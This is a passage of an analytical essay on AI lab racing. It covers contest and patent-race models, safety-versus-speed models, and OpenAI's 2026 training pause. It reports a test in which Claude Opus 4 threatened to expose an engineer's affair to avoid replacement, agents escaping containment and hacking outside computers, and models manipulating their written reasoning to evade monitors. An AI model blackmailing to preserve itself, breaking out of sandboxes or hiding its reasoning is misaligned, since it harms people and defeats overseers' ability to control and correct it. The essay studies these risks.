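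GPT-4o's flattery fits this argument because public use quickly exposed it, and OpenAI could then restore the previous version. After an air crash, too, investigators can find the cause and engineers can change the other aircraft. But Gan models the loss of human control over AI as permanent, and nobody would be able to correct a failure of that kind.

Early release can still help if smaller failures come first and serve as warnings, which is more likely for some dangers than for others. Releasing a weak model may reveal that users become emotionally dependent on it, and that lesson probably applies to a stronger model too. But developers would learn much less about how to detect deception from a model that is too weak to deceive its users.

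Keeping a model away from the public doesn't remove the danger either. In Gan's model, some of the risk builds up with each month at a given level of capability, because a model in use has repeated opportunities to do harm. The rest comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself, however slowly a lab does it. SSI has no public users who could misuse its models, but it still takes the risk of training them.

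A model that learns on the job would combine the two kinds of risk, because using it would make it more capable. Patel pointed out that if copies of one model learned different jobs and pooled what they learned, the result could amount to a superintelligence even if the model never improved its own software. A small first release might therefore eventually have large effects. Tests before release would also be less informative, because the model would keep changing afterwards. Globes reports that earlier attempts to train models while they were in use led to uncontrolled loss of information or safety restraints.

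Labs can also find serious faults without releasing anything. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it tested the model in a fictional company where an engineer was about to replace it. Emails showed that the engineer was having an affair, and the model often threatened to reveal it unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. Anthropic learned about this behaviour without any real person being threatened. Aircraft makers load wings far beyond normal limits before an airliner carries passengers, so Patel's comparison understates the value of testing. But internal tests mostly find faults that somebody thought to look for, and simulated users and paid experts only partly fill that gap.

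### Learning by adoption and learning by waiting

Economists have modelled this choice, and their conclusions depend on how people learn about a danger. Gan summarises three models. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans (2025), a different economist from Li Gan, assumes that the learning comes from adoption itself, which generally favours faster adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a firm that learns both by doing and by waiting, and derive a speed limit that adapts as the firm learns.

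A simple example shows why the source of learning matters so much. Suppose a new model has a hidden fault and people have n conversations with it each month. Each conversation has a probability h of causing harm and a probability d of revealing the fault. Researchers may also discover the fault without any help from users, at a rate of w per month. The fault then causes harm hn times a month, and somebody discovers it after 1/(dn + w) months on average. The expected number of harmful conversations before discovery is

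hn / (dn + w)

The table uses illustrative values of 10 in a million for h, 1 in a million for d, and 0.5 for w, so researchers working alone would need two months on average.

| Conversations a month | Harm if people learn only from use | Harm if people learn only by waiting | Harm if people learn both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 million | 10 | 200 | 9.5 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 20,000 | 10 |

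If people learn only from use, n cancels out, so a small release causes as much harm as a large one before anyone finds the fault. Finding it takes ten months at 100,000 conversations a month, compared with three days at 10 million a month. With a small release, customers also wait longer for the benefits. This is the argument for faster adoption.

If people can learn about a fault only by waiting, each extra user adds harm without speeding up its discovery, so it is better to start small. If they can learn from both waiting and use, a small release gives researchers a good chance of finding the fault before many people encounter it. The lab can then expand the release as it becomes more confident.

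Repair time strengthens the case for starting small. If the lab takes a week to fix the fault after discovering it, a model with 100,000 conversations a month causes about 0.2 more cases of harm, one with 10 million causes 23 more, and one with a billion causes about 2,300 more. Even a lab that can learn only from its users therefore has a reason not to release a model to everyone at once.

When a harm can't be undone, the chance that it happens even once before anyone finds the fault matters more than the average number of cases. With the same numbers, that chance is 91 percent when people learn only from use, whatever the size of the release. Combining research with a small release lowers it to 63 percent, which is still far too high for a catastrophe. Release is a sensible way to learn about such a danger only if warnings are much more common than disasters. Otherwise the lab has to find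 the fault before release, and waiting longer won't help if its researchers can't find it.

SSI's strategy makes most sense if research can reveal the worst dangers before release and public use mainly reveals those a lab can fix. SSI can also learn from the failures of its rivals' models without having users itself. But the more its method differs from theirs, the less it can learn from their failures, and SSI expects to compete with so little compute mainly because its method is different.

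## Why competing labs spend more and move faster than they would together

SSI can set its own pace because it has no market share to defend. A lab that sells its models has to choose its spending while its rivals choose theirs, and the value of each extra dollar depends on what the others spend. Economists call this a contest. In a simple version named after Gordon Tullock, a lab's chance of winning the prize equals its share of total spending.

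### A contest for $900 billion

Let R be the prize, x the lab's own spending and S the combined spending of its rivals. The lab expects a profit of

R × x/(x + S) − x

An extra dollar pays for itself as long as R × S/(x + S)² is greater than 1, where R is the value of the prize, x is the lab's own spending, and S is its rivals' combined spending. If three identical labs compete, S is 2x, and each lab spends 2R/9. For a prize of $900 billion, each spends $200 billion, has one chance in three of winning, and expects a profit of $100 billion.

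Suppose one lab halves its spending to $100 billion and the others do not. Its chance of winning falls to one in five, so it expects to win $180 billion and make a profit of $80 billion. If all three labs halve their spending, each still has one chance in three and expects a profit of $200 billion.

The labs gain so much from the joint cut because they spend mostly to take the prize from one another. When a lab spends a second $100 billion, its expected winnings rise by $120 billion and its rivals' fall by the same amount.

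A unilateral cut costs the lab little because the last dollar it was spending only just paid for itself. Cutting 10 percent costs it $0.7 billion of expected profit, and cutting 25 percent costs $4.5 billion. The cut also reduces the lab's loss if another lab wins, from $200 billion to $100 billion. That could keep a lab with limited cash from going bankrupt.

However, if its rivals respond, their best reply is to raise their spending slightly, to about $217 billion each, which leaves the cautious lab with an expected profit of $68 billion. The rivals gain from its restraint but have no reason to copy it. An agreement to limit spending would also need enforcement. If all three labs promised to spend $100 billion each, one that secretly spent $224 billion would expect a profit of $251 billion instead of $200 billion.

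The example assumes that the prize stays the same however little the labs spend. With less research, their models would probably be worse and earn less. If the labs all halved their spending, they would still be better off as long as the prize remained above $600 billion.

*Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that labs in this kind of contest spend the same fraction of the prize whatever its size. Three labs that expect a prize of $9 trillion would therefore want to spend $2 trillion each. More competitors also raise total spending. For a $900 billion prize, two labs spend $225 billion each, or $450 billion together, while four spend about $169 billion each, or $675 billion together.

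### When a small lead decides the outcome

In many markets, a small advantage brings a disproportionately large share. Economists model this by raising each lab's spending to a power τ before calculating its chance of winning. A lab that spends half as much as a rival is half as likely to win as that rival if τ is 1, but only one eighth as likely if τ is 3.

A high τ can describe a winner-take-all market, in which nearly every customer wants the best model. It can also describe self-reinforcing progress, in which a slightly better model speeds up research on its successor, so a small difference in spending grows into a large difference in capability.

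*From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the profit that each of k equal labs can expect:

R × (1/k − τ(k − 1)/k²)

With three labs and a $900 billion prize, this is $100 billion if τ is 1, $50 billion if τ is 1.25, and nothing if τ is 1.5 or more. At 1.5, the labs together spend the whole prize. At higher values, the usual calculation gives total spending greater than the prize, a problem that Tullock noticed, according to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026). A lab that expected to lose money would stay out.

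The table shows what happens to a lab that cuts its spending from $200 billion to $100 billion while its two rivals stay at $200 billion. Before the cut, the lab expects a profit of $100 billion in every case. If all three labs cut, each expects a profit of $200 billion.

| How strongly spending affects the outcome | Chance of winning after a unilateral cut | Expected profit after a unilateral cut |
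|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 26% | $135bn |
| τ = 1 | 20% | $80bn |
| τ = 1.5 | 15% | $35bn |
| τ = 3 | 6% | −$47bn |
| Highest spender takes everything | 0% | −$100bn |

A unilateral cut can therefore be profitable, cheap or ruinous, depending on τ. The OpenRouter sales data give a rough estimate of τ. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, if a lab halved its research and fell 4.1 months behind, its share would drop from 27 to about 12 percent. That implies a τ of about 1.4. At that value, three equal labs would each expect to keep only about $20 billion of a $900 billion prize. τ is probably lower for labs with large business customers.

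### Duplicated effort in patent races

The contest model leaves out timing, but labs also compete to be early. Economists have studied this as a patent race, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the whole reward. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays once for a research programme that may succeed at any moment. A larger programme is likely to succeed sooner.

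Loury found two kinds of waste. Each firm spends more than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores the harm it does to its rivals' chances. Too many firms also enter the race.

A numerical example shows how large this waste can be. Suppose each lab working alone would need six years on average to make a discovery worth $900 billion, and money received a year later is worth about 10 percent less. With two labs, the discovery takes three years on average. Adding a third cuts that to two years, which is worth about $58 billion to the three labs together. But the third lab expects to win $250 billion, most of which would otherwise have gone to the other two, so it would be willing to spend far more on research than the $58 billion its research adds.

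In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but the first discovery comes sooner. So racing has a benefit here, unlike in the spending contest. How much the labs duplicate each other depends on what they work on. Three labs using the same method may all make the same discovery within weeks of each other, whereas a lab that tries a neglected idea, as SSI says it does, duplicates less.

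### What makes a race a desperate scramble

In Loury's model, firms cannot adjust their spending during the race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models two competitors who can see who is ahead and respond. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reaches the same result for a two-stage race.

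In a small version of such a race, two labs compete for $900 billion, and the first to get two steps ahead wins it all. Each step is a spending contest with τ equal to 1.

| Position | Each lab's spending on the next step | What each lab can expect to gain from here |
|---|---|---|
| Level | $162bn | $168bn |
| One step ahead | $111bn | $653bn |
| One step behind | $25bn | $6bn |

When the labs are level, whichever wins the next step becomes the clear favourite, and the other is left with almost nothing. The difference between winning and losing that step is worth $647 billion, so both labs spend heavily. Once one lab is ahead, the follower would need to win a step just to draw level, and it expects to gain much less from doing so. It therefore spends little, which allows the leader to spend less too.

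A "desperate scramble" here means that the rivals are level, the next step decides most of the prize, and each lab spends much of what it hopes to win. If one of the level labs cuts its spending and falls a step behind, the scramble ends and combined spending on the next step drops from $324 billion to $136 billion, but that lab gives up nearly all its chance of the prize. If a lab that is ahead cuts its spending and lets its rival catch up, a scramble begins.

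Other models differ on how the leader and follower behave. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it can hope to jump ahead. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Steinmetz's *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2008) finds that when firms do not accumulate knowledge from earlier research, the leader tries harder as its lead grows, to avoid future competition, but that leaders may "rest on their laurels" when firms do accumulate it. AI labs accumulate knowledge, so a lab with a comfortable lead might slow down without any agreement.

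### Racing when everyone shares the danger

In the argument so far, a lab that races can hurt its rivals only by taking their winnings. If powerful AI might cause a catastrophe, each lab also bears the risk that the others create.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

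A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is that its AI is more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. These effects balance at

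s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With three teams, μ at 2 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of two thirds, so the probability of disaster is 33 percent. With five teams it is 60 percent. If the three teams have half as much enmity, they take every precaution and the danger disappears.

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the example with three hostile teams, the probability of disaster rises from 33 to 50 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 53 percent if all the capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

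A compute cut can therefore help or hurt, depending on which lab makes it. If the second-placed lab cuts and its capability falls, the leader can put more effort into safety. If the leader cuts, its lead narrows and it has a reason to take more risks.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Firms in this model also divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. A firm may still race because dropping out would not protect it from a disaster at another firm.

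### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Gan models the prize and the danger together and assigns numbers to both. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to use for research, which determines when they reach an AI that outperforms the top human experts. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business.

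Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee a win. If a lab arrives a year before two rivals that arrive at the same time, it wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

The table compares racing with several alternatives. Gan reports all the figures except the 37 months in the third row, which follow from his arrival equation.

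| Situation | Compute used for research | Months to arrival | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each lab takes full account of the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

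Delay makes the labs safer in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Starting from the racing pace, a one-month delay by every lab would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 percent to about 27 percent.

A racing lab turns this down. Arriving a month earlier gains it 0.25 percent from a shorter wait for its reward and another 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75 percent in total. If it delays alone, it removes only a third of the danger that an industry-wide delay would. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by the whole industry would reduce the danger by more than 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

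Under a common rule, one of the three labs wins the prize at any pace, so improving one lab's odds of winning no longer counts as a gain. The labs also account for all the danger. They keep slowing until another month of delay improves their safety by only 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower than when they compete.

The race for the prize and each lab's failure to count all the danger it adds reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the race first, that achieves 63 of the 69 points. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, removing the race then achieves only 27. Averaging the two results attributes about 65 percent of the reduction to the race.

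The prize accounts for less of the effect when the danger is smaller. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the prize's share averages 44 percent, so the unshared danger becomes the larger cause.

The number of labs also has a large effect. Two labs would use 11 percent of their compute for research and take about 28 months. Four would use 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months. Unlike Loury's firms, each lab races harder when it has more rivals, partly because it bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. If Gan instead counts a full share of danger for each additional lab, each may do less research, although the total danger still rises in the cases he calculated.

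Publishing research would slow labs down, whereas adding labs speeds them up. If every lab released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would advance all of them. Gan finds that in this ideal case, labs choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out a lot, so a lab can still gain a lead.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

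Gan also fixes one lab's research share at a lower level and lets the other two labs respond. The last two columns below give approximate values calculated from his formulas for the prize and for a lab's expected value.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Same share for all labs | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Change in its expected value |
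|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% | −1 to −2% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% | −3 to −4% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% | −20% |

Even if one lab nearly stops its research, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint does much less than a rule for all. But 27 percent is a fair share for one lab out of three, and moderate restraint leaves that lab only slightly worse off. A lab that cuts its research from 50 to 10 percent of compute loses much of its chance of the prize, but all three labs are more likely to survive, which nearly makes up for the loss. The net loss could be even smaller, because Gan leaves out the revenue the lab could earn by using the freed chips to serve customers.

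All these results depend on assumed scenarios. The 18 months and the 75 percent both come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their compute for research, then set the strength of the prize race so that the labs would choose this share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but it cannot prove that competition is the reason labs move fast. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition fits, because impatience and unshared danger alone push the labs past the assumed speed.

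The most important assumption may be that safety knowledge builds up with time. If researchers learned nothing useful during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the labs. The 69-month figure comes from a case where labs nearly stop capability research and earn nothing in the meantime, so it is a less realistic guide than the 12-month limit.

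### When rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where the top development speed is 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" here means developing no faster than safety allows.

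Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate α, and the same progress by its rival lowers it at a rate β. A firm that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − g of capability each year. If both firms race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β from its rival's. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

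(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Below the lower threshold, racing benefits both firms more than the danger harms them, so they cannot sustain pacing. Above the upper threshold, a firm would rather slow down even if its rival kept racing, so racing cannot last. Between the two, each firm wants to match its rival's choice to pace or race.

Suppose α is 20 percent, β is 10 percent and g is one half. The firms then race if the risk of disaster is below 5 percent a year and pace if it is above 10 percent. Between those thresholds, they may do either. Faster-growing profits raise both thresholds, so a lab whose revenue is multiplying every year would need to see a much greater danger before it slowed down voluntarily.

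In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down until its rival, which never slows, has caught up. The leader earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small because the danger in the example is close to the level at which slowing alone would become profitable.

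The threat of a future race can hold the firms to a slower pace. Each firm keeps to the slower pace as long as the other always has, and both race forever after any breach. A firm that cheats gains a lead but loses the benefits of joint restraint. In the middle range, the firms can sustain the slower pace if each promptly sees what the other is doing.

### Why secrecy makes this harder

A lab can develop a model months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay L between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can race in secret for L years and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by cheating, and if the delay is long enough, the threat of a race no longer deters cheating.

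The delay matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 12 percent a year on future profits, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to three years if the risk of disaster is 6 percent a year. If the risk is 5.2 percent, they can tolerate a delay of at most seven months, slightly less than the 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track models inside the labs could shorten the effective delay.

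Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the problem of trust. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and it does not know whether its rival is rational enough to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly, a race to disaster can sustain itself. When trust is low, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

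Transparency helps in these models but increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they can learn how close the race is but can't reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Real labs are closer to these firms because they make many decisions over several years, though a lab that learns it has fallen just behind may still be tempted to take risks.

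### How well real labs fit these models

Real labs serve different customers rather than competing for a single prize that one of them wins outright, and Amodei expects three or four suppliers to share the market. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that choose their capabilities and then their prices, and finds that competition can reduce what each earns from extra capability, which can weaken their incentive to improve. A shared market lowers τ and reduces what a lab loses by cutting its compute spending alone.

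The labs' beliefs may have the opposite effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier labs spend more on research than they otherwise would because they believe that winning the race to AGI means deciding the fate of humanity. For a lab with that belief, the prize is much larger than any profit. If it also distrusts its rivals, its enmity in Armstrong's sense is high.

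Labs with different beliefs about the prize should spend different amounts. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) shows that a contestant's effort rises with the value it places on the prize and falls as its costs rise. Suppose one of the three labs in the first example thinks the prize is worth $1.8 trillion, while the others still think it is worth $900 billion. The optimist spends $432 billion, and the other two do best to cut their spending from $200 billion to $144 billion each. Their expected profit falls to $36 billion each, but trying to keep up would reduce it further. This resembles early 2026, when OpenAI planned for far more compute than Anthropic.

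In the first example, a lab could cut cheaply because it was already spending as much as was worthwhile. A lab that lacks the money or chips to reach that level loses more from each dollar it cuts. If it can afford only $100 billion against its rivals' $200 billion each, halving its spending saves $50 billion but lowers its expected profit by $30 billion. A richer lab that goes from $200 billion to $100 billion saves twice as much, and its expected profit falls by only $20 billion. Anthropic was short of compute in early 2026, so its position was closer to that of the poorer lab.

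The prediction that followers give up fits Inflection but not Moonshot, which has kept competing about three months behind the leaders. SSI better fits the idea that a follower stays in the race only if it can hope to jump ahead.

Long contracts also make real labs slower to respond than the firms in most of these models. In this respect they are more like Loury's firms, which pay in advance, than Harris and Vickers's, which adjust at every step. A cut by one lab would therefore take a year or more to affect how much compute rivals buy, but rivals could more quickly change how much of it they use for research.

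*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which two players ran competing AI companies. In each round, a player could develop safely or move 50 percent faster at the risk of losing everything if they won. For a player who always took the faster option, this risk was as high as 60 percent in one version and 90 percent in another. The experiment found no clear difference in behaviour between the two versions. Exploratory analysis linked risky choices to the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. If executives behave similarly, rivals' actions may affect a lab's speed more than a higher estimate of the danger would.

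## Slowing down alone or together: OpenAI's 2026 pause and the pacing proposals

OpenAI tried slowing down on its own in the summer of 2026. During internal tests, its AI agents had escaped the closed systems meant to contain them and broken into other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic had experienced similar but less serious incidents. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed the training of its next models.

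### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, the company attacked its own research systems to find and fix weak points, and extended its monitoring. The two weeks had ended by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could check the models' behaviour before starting the large one, for which OpenAI gave no start date.

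It also gave no dates for the two weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, so the pause may have begun before August.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research moving first. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

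In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine what the model did and how it reasoned. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. This overhead falls on internal research, not on customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company has not said how much of its total compute it monitors.

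OpenAI did not cut its total compute or number of users. It kept working on customer products, and its spending rose sharply in the second half of the year. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. About a week later, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing subscribers using Astra. Cheaper plans and the API stayed open (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was therefore slowing its training of stronger models while it had more demand than it could serve.

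### What the pause cost

The direct cost of the incident was small. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in a year, which is about $15 million every three hours. The company said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

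Research as a whole did not visibly slow. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. AI agents now do much of this work. But hundreds of small experiments may teach OpenAI less than the one large run it postponed.

Monitoring could delay research more than the pause did, because it continues. If OpenAI monitored all its research compute at a 20 percent overhead, it would need 1.2 chips to do the work of one. With the exponents Tadepalli and Gan use, research would proceed at 91 or 92 percent of its former pace, and OpenAI would lose about a month of progress a year. If the monitoring covered half its research compute, the loss would be a little over two weeks a year, about as long as the pause.

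OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, and its run rate ended November about $12 billion below what the company had expected. Based on the OpenRouter estimates, a two-week delay could explain roughly a third of that gap. A lab with 27 percent of the market that fell two weeks behind and stayed there would drop to about 25 percent and lose 8 percent of its revenue, which for OpenAI is about $4 billion a year. The true effect is probably smaller, since most of OpenAI's customers switch less easily than OpenRouter's and much of the company's research never stopped.

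The timing of the revenue weakness doesn't suggest that the pause caused it either. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that revenue grew only 18 percent between the first and second quarters, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, which had disappointed investors before OpenAI announced the pause. In the third quarter, which included all or most of the pause, revenue grew by about half. The weakness came later, at the same time as poor reviews of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and a company that turns away subscribers for lack of chips loses some revenue whatever it does about training.

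Postponing the run could still set OpenAI back. Altman said that OpenAI would release its next model soon, but that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6.2 may have been one of those, and nobody outside the company can tell how good it would have been without the pause. If the large run stayed on hold for months, most of the effect would appear in 2027.

### Was safety the real reason?

Liu also reports that some online commenters called the announcement marketing. Others pointed to recent departures of OpenAI managers and suggested that labs might start using safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily check these suspicions, because only OpenAI sees the runs and decides when they are safe to resume.

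The security incident was real, however, and it gave OpenAI a good reason to stop. Astra also succeeded when it was released two weeks after the announcement, so the company was not hiding a failure of that model. Astra's success is weaker evidence about the large run OpenAI postponed, because outsiders could not distinguish technical trouble there from caution.

OpenAI's earlier conduct gives the sceptics some support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. He also reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI's revenue growth had disappointed investors, so it also had a commercial reason to wait. A lab that wants credit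 for restraint therefore needs someone independent to confirm which runs it stopped and why.

### Who would slow down, and on what conditions

Anthropic had argued in June 2026 against one lab pausing alone, saying this would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation that was needed, according to Quartz (2026). In Anthropic's view, a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

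In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the pessimism behind the statement and argued that superintelligence should not be confined to a few institutions, according to Semafor.

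OpenAI paused days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused some training too by early September. In the contest models, rivals respond to one lab's restraint by spending slightly more, but here the main rival slowed down within about two weeks. However, Anthropic had also experienced incidents, so it may have been responding to the same danger rather than to OpenAI's example.

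In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He argues that labs have to watch what their models do because there is no good theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. OpenAI's main method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. If so, faster progress makes models more capable while weakening a tool that labs use to check them.

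Pachocki promised that OpenAI would pause further scaling on its own when necessary. But he thought this would not be enough, and wanted governments or other bodies to require all labs to meet shared safety standards before they continue. He also explained that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly develops its own successors, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, points out that OpenAI reported on the same day that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked.

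Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs, but acknowledged that some competitors might refuse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he said publicly a few days later that pacing would have a cost but would be worth it, because it would maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly. He did not put a number on the cost.

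Amodei made the most detailed proposal. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and researchers would have had nothing useful to study. He thinks that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment fails, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. This is the assumption on which Gan's results depend most, that safety knowledge grows during a delay. Amodei's plan has three steps:

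1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access to its models, training processes and safety practices, much like the access its own employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that both sides can verify.

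Anthropic committed to acting without other labs only on the evaluators, and it had begun working with them by November. It wants others to join it in the remaining steps. Its S-1 reportedly takes the same position. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement Anthropic's core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. Yet in November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would rather have everyone slow down but expects to race until they do. Still, investors buying its shares are paying for a plan that its chief executive wants the law to restrict.

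### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia, and SpaceX's AI business, xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. An external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work, and a committee of the company's board is to review the auditors' reports.

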